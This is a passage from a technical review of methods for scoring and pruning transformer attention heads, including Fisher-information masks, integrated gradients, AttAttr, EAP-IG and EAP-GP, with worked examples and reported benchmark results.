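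The gradient results for Mistral-7B are strange because removing 128 heads raised perplexity to 93.6, while removing 256 gave only 13.3. If the method used one fixed ranking, the larger set contains the smaller one, and removing the additional heads reversed most of the increase. That would be an extreme case of joint removal doing less damage than the sum of the heads' separate effects. The results come from only one random seed, so an error in one of the runs is also possible.

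Liu and Liu (2025), in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, delete the query and key matrices in the highest layers without scoring individual heads, on the grounds that attention matters less there. Each position in those layers then processes only its own value vector. Working down from the top, they try several multipliers for each layer's attention output and keep the one that gives the lowest perplexity with the earlier choices fixed. For eight layers, this takes about 80 perplexity evaluations.

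In LLaMA-3.1-8B, this method removed attention from a quarter of the heads and averaged 31.1% on five text-generation tasks, compared with 20.6% for LLM-Pruner and 43.1% for the full model. On school mathematics problems, it scored 36.2% and LLM-Pruner scored 2.6%. The two interventions are not equivalent, because Liu and Liu keep the value and output matrices, so their heads still produce output, while LLM-Pruner deletes heads completely. When Liu and Liu also pruned MLP weights so that both methods removed the same number of parameters, their average was still 29.1%.

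Fine-tuning can hide the differences between methods. Gabetni and colleagues compared their first-order score with a circuit-based selection, which used validation data to find the heads that mattered for accuracy and for recognising unfamiliar inputs. In an image classifier reduced from 12 to 8 heads per layer and then fine-tuned, accuracy was 80.7% with the first-order score and 80.2% with the circuit-based selection, against 80.7% for the original model. In CLIP, reduced from 12 to 10 heads per layer without fine-tuning, average accuracy over nine datasets was 60.8% with the first-order score and 71.9% with the circuit-based selection, against 73.7% for the original model.

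## Pruning with the Fisher information of head masks

Products of gate gradients can be used to estimate, with little compute, how heads interact in their effect on the loss. *A Fast Post-Training Pruning Framework for Transformers* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses them to prune models without retraining. The method holds a fine-tuned model's weights constant and puts a gate, or mask variable, on every attention head and every feed-forward neuron. BERT-base has about 37,000 of these gates, compared with 110 million weights, so a small sample of data is enough to set them.

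### From the loss to a matrix of gradient products

Let $m$ be the vector of gates. The vector $\mathbf{1} - m$ then has a 1 for each removed unit and a 0 for each unit that stays. In this notation, the second-order estimate for removing a set of units becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(m) \approx \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{1}) - g^\top(\mathbf{1} - m) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{1} - m)^\top H (\mathbf{1} - m),$$

where $g$ contains the average gate gradients and $H$ is the Hessian. Kwon and colleagues drop the gradient term, as Le Cun and colleagues did in Optimal Brain Damage, on the assumption that training has reached a minimum. They then replace the Hessian with the empirical Fisher information matrix,

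$$F_{hk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x g_h(x)\, g_k(x),$$

where $g_h(x)$ is the gate gradient of head $h$ on example $x$ with its correct label. The predicted cost of removing a set $S$ is half the sum of the entries $F_{hk}$ for all $h$ and $k$ in $S$. If we ignore the off-diagonal entries, each head contributes only $\tfrac{1}{2}F_{hh}$. Its score $F_{hh}$ is the mean squared gate gradient, which differs from the score of Michel and colleagues in using squares instead of absolute values and in having no normalisation by layer.

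Multiplying out the products gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h,k \in S} F_{hk} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_x \Big(\sum_{h \in S} g_h(x)\Big)^2.$$

Apart from its sign, the inner sum is the first-order estimate of how removing the whole set of heads changes the loss on one example. The empirical Fisher matrix therefore contains no second derivatives. The predicted increase in loss from removing a set comes from squaring the same linear estimates as before and averaging them over examples.

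The off-diagonal entries still add information. Here are two pairs of heads, each with gate gradients on two examples:

| Pair | Gradients on example 1 | Gradients on example 2 | Score of each head | Off-diagonal entry | Cost of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

All four heads have the same score, and removing any one of them is predicted to raise the loss by 0.5. In the first pair, the heads push the loss in the same direction on every example, so removing both is predicted to raise it four times as much as removing one. In the second pair, the heads' effects cancel on every example, so removing both is predicted to leave the loss unchanged.

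### Search, swap and rescale

The method first searches for a mask that meets a limit on floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic needed to process an input. All heads take the same number of FLOPs as one another, and so do all feed-forward neurons. For each possible number of heads, from 0 to 144 in BERT-base, the search keeps the highest-scoring heads and uses the remaining FLOPs for as many of the highest-scoring neurons as possible. It then chooses the option in which the removed units have the lowest total score. Kwon and colleagues prove that no other mask within the limit has a lower total, but the proof covers only the sum of the diagonal scores, so another mask may give a lower actual loss. A variant for limits on running time uses measured speeds, because removing units from an already narrow layer hardly makes it faster.

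The next stage uses each layer's full block of the Fisher matrix to swap removed heads with remaining ones in that layer, keeping the number removed fixed. It goes through the removed heads from highest to lowest score and swaps each one if doing so lowers the predicted loss.

Suppose we must remove two of a layer's three heads. On two examples, heads A and B each have gate gradients of 1 and −1, while head C has −1.1 and 1.1. The scores are 1, 1 and 1.21, so the search removes A and B, which is predicted to raise the loss by 2. The gradients of B and C sum to −0.1 and 0.1, so removing C instead of A lowers the predicted increase to 0.005.

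Finally, the method rescales the surviving gates so that they can take values other than 1. Working from the first layer to the last, it solves a least-squares problem,

$$\min_{m}\; \|A m - b\|^2,$$

where each column of $A$ holds the output of one surviving head on the sample data. The vector $b$ is the difference between the original model's residual stream after the layer and the pruned model's stream before it. If two heads write the same vector and the method has removed one of them, a gate of 2 on the other restores the layer's output exactly. Because the target is the residual stream, a later layer can also correct some of the error from earlier ones. A penalty keeps the gates close to 1. If any gate falls outside the range from −10 to 10, the method discards the solution for that layer and stops rescaling.

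### Results on BERT and DistilBERT

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, and on two versions of SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark. They used 2,000 training examples per task and averaged over ten random seeds. They cut compute by 30–40% in BERT-base and by up to 50% in DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate it, while losing at most 1% accuracy. The pruned BERT-base ran up to 1.56 times as fast as the original.

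Pruning took 39 seconds on average for GLUE and 135 seconds for SQuAD, while four methods that retrain the model took 5 to 33 hours on a single GLUE task. Rescaling took most of the pruning time, and the search took about a tenth of a second.

The table shows the results for BERT-base after each stage, with a limit of 60% of the original compute:

| Stage | MNLI | SST-2 | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | Average of all eight tasks |
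|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.5 | 93.6 | 88.5 | 76.8 | 87.6 |
| Search | 81.2 | 92.1 | 82.7 | 71.1 | 84.5 |
| Search and swaps | 81.8 | 92.1 | 84.5 | 72.4 | 85.1 |
| All three stages | 82.5 | 92.5 | 86.7 | 75.3 | 86.3 |

The swaps recovered 0.6 of the 3.2 points lost in the search, and rescaling recovered another 1.3. Accounting for interactions within layers therefore helped, but less than rescaling, which does not use the Fisher matrix. In a separate comparison using the same search, Fisher scores worked better than weight magnitudes and another gradient-based score.

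These experiments provide only indirect evidence about heads, because Kwon and colleagues pruned heads and feed-forward neurons together. Each layer of BERT-base has 12 heads and 3,072 feed-forward neurons, and we cannot tell how much of the gain from swapping came from the heads.

### Fisher scores in 2025 and 2026

In *Spectral-Aligned Pruning for Universal Error-Correcting Code Transformers*, Cho, Park and colleagues (2026) use the score almost unchanged to prune heads and feed-forward channels in a model that corrects errors in transmitted data. The model handles many error-correcting codes, and computing a mask for each would take too long, so they reuse masks between codes with a similar structure. They fine-tune each pruned model afterwards, which makes it harder to judge the masks.

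Other researchers adapt the score to interventions that leave the head in place. *BOSCH* (2026) includes a Fisher score as a baseline for choosing which heads of a language model can be limited to nearby tokens. This score multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, squares the product and finds the share of the total from tokens within a given distance. Adding the products before squaring would give the squared gate gradient. Squaring each product separately stops positive and negative terms from cancelling. This helps identify which distances matter but does not predict the effect of removing the head.

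*HeSS* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared gradients of a head's query weights to decide how much of that head's attention a 3D vision model can skip. Query gradients suit this better than gate gradients would, because skipping part of the attention changes the attention weights without removing the head.

A Fisher score for an ordinary weight doesn't account for how far pruning moves that weight. A weight may have a large squared gradient but already be so close to zero that removing it changes almost nothing. Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, found that ranking weights by Fisher information alone was worse than ranking them by size in three of four combinations of network and dataset, and that methods combining the two did better than either. Gates avoid this problem because removing one always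 moves it from 1 to 0, and the gate gradient already reflects the size of the head's output.

Squared weight gradients can still identify important units. *Less is MoE* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2026) averages them over the weights of each feed-forward neuron in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many feed-forward networks. Setting 12 of 1.35 million neurons to zero reduced one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.9% to 0.8%. *Supernodes and Halos* (2026) instead scores feed-forward channels by the product of activation and gradient. The score omits interactions, which the paper tests with pruning experiments.

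Some optimisers already keep a running average of squared gradients during training, and *Fishers for Free?* (2025) uses this average instead of computing the Fisher score separately. At 75% pruning, this gave an accuracy of 63.9%, compared with 64.8% for a separately computed Fisher score and 58.8% for random pruning. The method would not work directly for head gates, because training does not update them, so the optimiser keeps no average for them.

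Xu and colleagues object that Fisher-based methods, such as that of Kwon and colleagues, become too computationally demanding and numerically unstable in large language models. The objection is stronger for feed-forward neurons than for heads, because a layer with 10,000 neurons needs a block of 100 million entries, while a layer with 32 heads needs only 1,024. These methods also need a large enough sample, since the rank of the empirical Fisher matrix cannot exceed the number of examples. With fewer examples than gates, they predict no increase in loss for some combinations of gate changes, regardless of their actual effect.

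The rescaling stage avoids these problems. *Lightweight and Post-Training Structured Pruning for On-Device Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same idea, adjusting the gates of the remaining neurons to reproduce the original output of each set of weights.

### When the empirical Fisher matrix resembles the Hessian

The true Fisher matrix averages gradient products over labels drawn from the model's own predictions. The empirical Fisher matrix uses the labels in the data instead, so despite its name it is not an estimate of the model's Fisher information. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, show that the two matrices approach each other, and the Hessian, at a minimum of the loss if the model can represent the true distribution of labels and is trained on enough data for its size. They consider these conditions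 unlikely in practice.

To see how far apart the matrices can be, take a model that gives the right one of two answers a probability of 0.9, and a head that adds 2 to the logit difference. With the logistic loss, its gate gradient is −0.2 for the right label and 1.8 for the wrong one. The empirical Fisher entry for this example is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. The true Fisher entry is

$$0.9 \times 0.2^2 + 0.1 \times 1.8^2 = 0.36,$$

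which equals the second derivative of the loss with respect to the gate. The empirical value is nine times too small. If one in ten similar examples had the other label, the empirical average would also be 0.36. But if the model has learned to answer all of them correctly, the empirical matrix understates the curvature.

The gap grows as the model becomes more confident. When the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the empirical entry is 1/99 of the true one. This can distort the ranking, because a head that matters on examples the model has learned well loses more of its score than a head that matters on uncertain ones. Kwon and colleagues may have had this problem, since they sampled from the fine-tuning data. Kunstner and colleagues recommend drawing a label at random from the model's predictions, which gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher matrix with the same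 amount of computation.

The empirical matrix may still identify the directions in which the loss curves most. *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (2026) compared the Hessian with the covariance of the gradients in a small transformer. For the query, key and value weights, the five leading directions of the two matrices overlapped by 0.75 to 0.90, but the overlap was only about 0.1 for directions ranked 180 to 200. This is a poor sign for pruning, which depends on finding changes that barely affect the loss, although the comparison involved directions among weights and not head gates.

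### Away from a minimum

If the model is not at a minimum, the dropped gradient term can be larger than the remaining term. Suppose one head's gate gradient is −0.3 on every example, a second's is 0.3 on every example, and a third's is −0.3 on half the examples and 0.3 on the other half. All three have a Fisher score of 0.09, so the predicted increase in loss from removing any one of them is 0.045. To first order, however, removing the first raises the average loss by 0.3, removing the second lowers it by 0.3, and removing the third leaves it unchanged.

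The Fisher score cannot separate these cases because it is a mean square, which, as Kunstner and colleagues point out for gradients in general, equals the variance plus the square of the mean. Away from a minimum, or on data unlike the training data, the score therefore includes the average gradient, but without its sign. Keeping the gradient term would take almost no extra computation, because it is just the average of the stored gradients.

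Another solution is to choose a loss that always has a minimum at the unpruned model. *CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. At the unpruned model, this loss has zero gradient, so dropping the first-order term introduces no error, and the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the gates is the true Fisher matrix.

Gong and colleagues compute the matrix from ablations rather than gradients. They remove each unit in turn, record how the logits change, and take weighted products of these changes. For an 8-billion-parameter model with 768 units (heads and groups of feed-forward neurons), this takes 768 ablations, whereas testing every pair would take 294,528. They then prune units one at a time with a greedy search like that of Xu and colleagues, using a separate set of data to choose how heavily to weight the interactions.

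To isolate the benefit of interactions, they compared this order with one based only on the effect of removing each head or feed-forward group alone, keeping the same balance between the two types. With 30% of the parameters removed, accounting for interactions lowered perplexity by 8.2 and raised average accuracy on 12 tasks by 1.1 points. With 20% removed, it lowered perplexity by only 0.4 but raised accuracy by 1.2 points.

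### Redundant heads with no gradient

Kwon and colleagues write that the off-diagonal entries capture the interaction between two redundant heads in a layer. This is only partly true. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|F_{hk}| \le \sqrt{F_{hh}\,F_{kk}},$$

so an off-diagonal entry cannot exceed the geometric mean of the two diagonal ones. If the predicted cost of removing either head alone is 0.001, the predicted cost of removing both is at most 0.004.

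The Fisher matrix detects two heads that write the same vector if changing that vector still changes the loss. Their gate gradients are then equal on every example, and the predicted loss increase from removing both is four times that from removing one, which is the upper limit. The matrix fails when either head is enough on its own, as in the OR gate, where the gradients for both heads are zero.

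Suppose the output of such an OR gate is multiplied by 4 to give the logit difference, and the loss is logistic. Removing both heads lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0 and raises the loss by 0.67. Every entry of the Fisher matrix is zero, so the predicted rise is also zero. Drawing labels from the model does not change this, because neither head's mask affects the logits to first order. Even the true Hessian, which takes more computation, would predict a rise of only 0.07.

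CoCurve has the same limitation, because a head whose removal leaves the logits unchanged has no measured response to multiply with another head's.

The bound is less restrictive when a low-scoring head interacts with high-scoring ones. With diagonal entries of 0.01 and 1, the off-diagonal entry can reach 0.1, ten times the smaller score. Among the 768 units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gong and colleagues found 87 with low individual importance but large total interactions. In five models, they compared removing such units with removing units of equally low importance but weak interactions. Removing the strongly interacting units did more damage in 19 of 20 groups of tasks, by up to 23.7 percentage points. Off-diagonal entries can therefore help prevent damaging removals, even though they miss complete redundancy.

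The swap stage also ignores every interaction between layers, so it cannot detect a backup head in a later layer. *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation* (2026) found evidence that such interactions matter in four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. Compressing strongly coupled layers together did more damage than the total damage from compressing each one separately.

Searching for the lowest predicted increase in loss makes these errors more harmful, because it favours sets whose effect on the loss the matrix underestimates. Fully redundant heads have a predicted increase of zero, so they are among the first pruned. Ye and Zhang (2026) prove in *PruneShift* that a prediction can rank almost all masks correctly and still lead to a bad choice. If it swaps only the best two of 100 masks, the Spearman correlation is above 0.9999, but the chosen mask can be worse than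 the best one by any amount. In one of their experiments, masks chosen by predicted loss were better than fixed alternatives in 7 of 20 comparisons and worse in 6, and the other 7 were inconclusive.

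## Integrated gradients over attention weights

A gradient taken in the normal model gives the slope of the metric at a single point. Integrated gradients average the slope along a path from a baseline to the normal activation, so they also capture changes in the metric along the way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to divide a network's output among its input features. Other researchers later applied it to attention weights and to the connections between heads.

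### Averaging the slope along a path

For a function $F$ with input $x$ and baseline $x'$, the attribution of the $i$-th input is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values. The integral is the average slope along this line, so the attribution is a slope times a distance, like the first-order estimate, but it uses the average slope instead of the local one. The attribution measures what the input adds, so the effect of removing the input has the opposite sign.

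Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the slope is 0, so the gradient assigns the input no importance, although setting it to 0 would lower the output by 1. On the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, which matches that drop.

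This works in general because of a property called completeness: the attributions add up to the total change,

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

By the chain rule, $F$ changes along the path at the rate $\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\partial F/\partial x_i$, and integrating this rate gives the total change in $F$.

In practice, a program averages the gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the total change, and they recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is too far off. A few steps can be enough for a simple curve. The smooth-step head in the opening section has a true effect of −3.95. The slope at the start gave an estimate of −0.27, while five evenly spaced gradients give −3.92.

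Completeness determines only the sum of the attributions. Integrating gradients along any smooth path from the baseline to the input satisfies it, and different paths give different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with the same role and the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that several sets of axioms lead to the same choice, but that each set fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance.

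Even the straight-line path can give a misleading score for removal. Take $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. The first input is the smaller one all along the path, so it gets a score of 1 and the second gets 0. But removing either input by setting it to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

### How AttAttr scores a head

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied integrated gradients to the attention weights of BERT. Their method, AttAttr, handles one layer at a time. Let $A_h$ be the matrix of attention weights of head $h$, with an entry for each pair of positions, and let $A$ contain the matrices of all heads in the layer. $F(A)$ is the probability that the model gives the correct label when the layer uses these weights. The calculation has four steps:

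1. Run the model on an example and store the layer's attention weights.
2. Multiply all the layer's matrices by 1/20, then by 2/20, and so on up to 1. Each time, run the rest of the model and compute the gradient of $F$ at every attention weight.
3. Average the 20 gradients and multiply each average by the actual attention weight.
4. Take the largest entry in each head's matrix and average it over examples.

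Written as formulas, with $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the attribution matrix and the head score are

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h = A_h \odot \frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial F\big(\tfrac{k}{20}A\big)}{\partial A_h}, \qquad I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{i,j}\,(\mathrm{Attr}_h)_{ij}\Big].$$

With one step instead of 20, the matrix would contain the products of attention weights and local gradients that add up to the gate gradient. Scaling the attention weights is equivalent to moving the gates, so with 20 steps the entries of $\mathrm{Attr}_h$ add up to the head's gate gradient, averaged over the steps as all the gates in the layer open together from 0 to 1. By completeness, the sums for all the layer's heads add up to the difference between $F$ in the normal model and $F$ with all these heads removed, apart from the error of using only 20 steps.

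### Moving one head or the whole layer

Suppose we instead move only one head's gate and leave the others at 1. The integral of its gate gradient is then

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial \xi_h}\,d\xi_h = F(\xi_h = 1) - F(\xi_h = 0),$$

which is the exact effect of ablating that head, with the sign reversed. A sum over steps approaches this value as the number of steps grows. There is rarely any reason to calculate it this way, since a single forward pass without the head gives the answer directly. The integral adds only a breakdown of the effect by pairs of positions.

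A path that moves the whole layer measures something else, because it divides the heads' joint effect among them. In the OR gate, $f = 1 - (1 - m_1)(1 - m_2)$, the gradient for the first head is $1 - m_2$. When both gates equal $\alpha$, this is $1 - \alpha$, and its average over the path is

$$\int_0^1 (1 - \alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The second head also gets 1/2. The table compares this pair of heads with the two other pairs from the discussion of pruning. Removing both heads in any of the three pairs lowers the output by 1.

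| Output | Gate gradients | Loss from removing each head alone | Scores from the joint path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough: $1 - (1 - m_1)(1 - m_2)$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Both heads are necessary: $m_1 m_2$ | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Main head and backup: $m_1 + m_2(1 - m_1)^2$ | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/3 |

Only the joint path gives scores that add up to the right total for all three pairs. Edin and colleagues explain the problem with separate removals by comparing the OR gate to a firing squad. If two soldiers fire and either shot is fatal, stopping just one doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them separately makes it seem that neither caused the death.

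The 20-step sum includes the gradient at the full model but not at the baseline, so it gives 0.475 for each head in the OR gate and 0.525 for each head when both are necessary. With one step, the sum uses only the ordinary gradient at the full model, which is 0 for each OR head and 1 for each necessary head.

A score of 1/2 for each redundant head makes an engineer less likely to prune both, but it also hides that one of them could be removed with no effect. Once one is removed, the effect of removing the other rises to 1, but a ranking computed at the start still lists it at 1/2. Guo and Sheridan criticise AttAttr and other one-time rankings for becoming outdated in this way.

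The layer path also misses redundancy between layers. If the two heads of the OR gate are in different layers, each head's gate stays at 1 while the other's varies, so both heads score 0. AttAttr therefore cannot detect a backup head in a later layer.

Ouyang, Chen and Epps (2026), in *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection*, describe AttAttr as scaling one head at a time while the others stay unchanged, but the formula of Hao and colleagues scales all heads in the layer together. If heads were scaled one at a time, each head's entries would sum to its ordinary ablation effect, and redundant heads would again get no attribution.

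### Pruning tests on BERT

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base separately on four classification datasets. MNLI and RTE test whether one sentence follows from another, MRPC tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, and SST-2 tests the sentiment of film reviews. For each dataset, they scored the heads on 200 held-out examples and then removed them in order from lowest score to highest. They compared AttAttr with the Taylor score of Michel and colleagues and with the change in accuracy measured when each head was removed alone.

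Ranking heads by AttAttr worked much better than ranking them by measured accuracy changes, which had also done badly in the tests by Michel and colleagues. AttAttr and the Taylor score were close overall, and Hao and colleagues call AttAttr only "competitive". AttAttr's advantage over the Taylor score was clearest on MNLI with only 10% of the heads left (about 14 of 144), where accuracy was about 60% with AttAttr and 40% with the Taylor score. The intact model scores about 83% and guessing among the three labels gives about 33%, so both pruned models had lost much of their ability by then.

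These 2020 results are also weak evidence about the benefit of averaging gradients, because AttAttr makes two other changes. It uses the probability of the correct label instead of the loss, and the largest entry instead of the absolute value of the sum. Running AttAttr with a single step would have separated the effect of averaging from the effects of these changes.

In another test, Hao and colleagues removed heads from every layer at once. Removing the two highest-scoring heads per layer caused an extreme drop in accuracy, while keeping only those two gave nearly 97% accuracy, which is higher than the intact model's accuracy on any class in the four datasets. The figure may be a percentage of the intact model's accuracy, or using the correct labels to score heads may have influenced which ones the researchers kept.

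The scores also transferred between similar tasks. Heads that scored highly on MNLI tended to score highly on RTE and MRPC, which also compare pairs of sentences, but the important heads for SST-2 differed from those for RTE and MRPC.

### The baseline, the maximum and the cost

AttAttr's path starts at an all-zero attention matrix and passes through matrices whose weights add up to less than 1 at each position. A softmax can't produce any of these, because its weights always add up to 1. Later layers may respond oddly to such inputs, and the average gradient includes those responses. Zero is still the right baseline for someone who plans to delete heads. A path from uniform attention would keep the sums at 1, but it would measure the effect of flattening the heads' attention instead of deleting their output.

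Ouyang and colleagues object that zero attention does not give a neutral output, because skip connections and any heads outside the integration path still carry information. To avoid this, their model for detecting when people switch tasks has a single head and no skip connection around it, so zero attention always gives the same output. The objection concerns how to interpret the attributions, since completeness holds for any baseline. It matters for explaining a whole prediction through attention, but less for pruning, which depends on what a head adds to a model whose other parts still work. Their solution cannot be applied to an existing transformer, which depends on its residual stream.

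Taking the maximum is a more serious problem for head scores because the heads' largest entries no longer add up to the layer's effect. Suppose one head has 100 entries of 0.01 each, while another has a single entry of 0.2 and zeros elsewhere. The sums are 1 and 0.2, but the maxima are 0.01 and 0.2, so the ranking reverses. If the second head also had negative entries totaling −0.6, its sum would be −0.4, so it would be harmful on balance, but its maximum would still be 0.2. The sum is therefore better for estimating what a head contributes, though the maximum is useful for finding heads with one strong connection.

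The path also makes AttAttr compute-intensive. Twenty steps for each of BERT's 12 layers require 240 forward and backward passes per example, although each can start at the layer in question. Hao and colleagues report about one second for a 128-token text on a V100 graphics processor. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, each layer requires the equivalent of about 60 forward passes, while ablating its 12 heads one at a time would require 12. In BERT, AttAttr therefore takes about five times as much compute as measuring every head's individual effect exactly, and the extra compute is worthwhile only for information about joint effects. In a model with 128 heads per layer, AttAttr would take less compute than ablation.

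### One path for every connection

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid a separate path for each layer by moving the model's input. Their method, EAP-IG, adds integrated gradients to edge attribution patching. It blends the token embeddings of the corrupted prompt, $e'$, with those of the clean prompt, $e$, and averages the gradients over the blends. The score of the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

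$$(a'_u - a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial M\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\big)}{\partial x_v}.$$

The same $m$ passes are enough to score all 32,491 edges counted in GPT-2 small. However, completeness no longer holds inside the model. A head's output generally follows a curve as the embeddings move in a straight line, but the formula multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the curve's endpoints.

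EAP-IG can use the KL divergence as its metric, unlike ordinary edge attribution patching, because the model's predictions on the blended prompts differ from its predictions on the clean ones.

Hanna and colleagues tested circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small, with $m = 5$. They measured faithfulness on the same scale as the MIB benchmark, where 1 means a match with the full model. Their results varied by task:

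- On IOI, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 0.8.
- On Greater-Than, EAP-IG was ahead of ordinary edge attribution patching by about 0.1 for small circuits. On naming the country for a given capital, it was ahead by at least 0.2 at every size.
- On subject–verb agreement, the ordinary method found completely unfaithful circuits until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the heads it chose had no incoming edges, so the procedure discarded them. The other methods gave a high score to the essential edge from the embeddings to the first MLP.
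- On naming the category of an object, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges. The ordinary method was only halfway there, and real patching did not reach full faithfulness either.

EAP-IG also did better than the ordinary method on the MIB benchmark, though not as well as GIM.

More accurate estimates do not fully explain these gains. EAP-IG scores had a Pearson correlation of over 0.8 with real patching on every task, always higher than that of the ordinary scores. But their average error was only slightly smaller, and the ordinary method ranked the full set of edges more accurately. EAP-IG's ranking was closer to that of real patching only for roughly the top 50 edges. Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG gets the critical edges right, which matters more for a circuit than the order of thousands of irrelevant ones.

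Hanna and colleagues varied the number of steps on three tasks, and every setting from 3 to 50 gave similarly faithful circuits. Averaging the gradients from only the clean and corrupted prompts matched EAP-IG on five of the six tasks. This two-point average is exact for a quadratic curve. For the earlier example $f(t) = 3.5 - t - t^2$, the slopes at the two ends are −1 and −3, and their average is the true effect, −2. For the smooth step, both ends have a slope of −0.27, so the average misses the drop just as the ordinary gradient does. The two-point method's strong results suggest that drops hidden between the endpoints are not the main problem on these tasks. Hanna and colleagues also suggest that finding a faithful circuit may not require an accurate integral.

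### EAP-GP and its adapted path

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that the straight path itself passes through saturated regions. For one edge in an IOI example, they found gradients close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, so some of EAP-IG's five steps contributed almost nothing.

Where the metric is flat along the path, the correct contribution is zero, and completeness still holds for the exact integral. The smooth step is also flat at both ends, yet five integration steps estimate it well. Flat stretches make the estimate inaccurate mainly when too few integration steps fall where the metric changes.

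EAP-GP, presented at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, chooses a path that depends on the model. Starting at the clean activation, it calculates how far the model's output is from the output with the corrupted activation. It then moves the activation in the direction that reduces the squared difference fastest:

$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{g_j}{\|g_j\|}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j}\,\|G(\gamma_j) - G(a')\|^2,$$

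where $G$ is the model's output. After five such steps, it averages the gradients of the metric at the points it has visited and multiplies the average by the straight-line difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

That multiplication is only correct for a straight path, so on a bent path the scores need not add up to the total change. The formula also makes every step one unit long, whatever the distance to the corrupted activation, and the path may not end there. EAP-GP is therefore better understood as a way to choose informative gradients than as an approximation of an integral.

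The circuits were still more faithful. With 97.5% of GPT-2 small's edges removed, the results were:

| Method | IOI, faithfulness | IOI, time | Greater-Than, faithfulness | Greater-Than, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

EAP-GP scored 17.7 points higher than EAP-IG on IOI but took almost five times as long. The extra compute alone probably does not explain the gain, since Hanna and colleagues had found no benefit from giving EAP-IG more steps. On Greater-Than and a gender bias test, the gain was only about two points. Zhang and colleagues also report that using more than five steps sometimes made EAP-GP's circuits worse. An approximation of an integral should normally improve with more steps, so this is another sign that EAP-GP works differently.

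### How much the circuits vary

A more faithful circuit could still depend heavily on the examples used to find it. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for EAP-IG on IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than. They created 100 versions of each dataset by drawing examples at random with replacement, a procedure called bootstrapping, and searched for a circuit in each version. They then compared pairs of circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges the two share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The mean values were:

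| Model | IOI | Subject–verb agreement | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 1.00 | not reported |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

The overall mean was 0.56. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement reached it.

When circuits are small, a few differing edges lower the index sharply. Two seven-edge circuits that share five edges have an index of 0.56 (5/9), and the Llama circuits in a related comparison had between 3 and 33 edges. Many of the circuits also reproduced the behaviour poorly. On IOI and subject–verb agreement, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% to 80% of inputs, so some of the instability may come from circuits that were too small to do the task.

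New datasets from the same generators gave a mean index of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80, so circuits seem more stable under changes in wording than under random resampling. But for IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the share of wrong answers was 66% with bootstrapping and 15% with new datasets, so the tests may have differed in more than how they varied the data.

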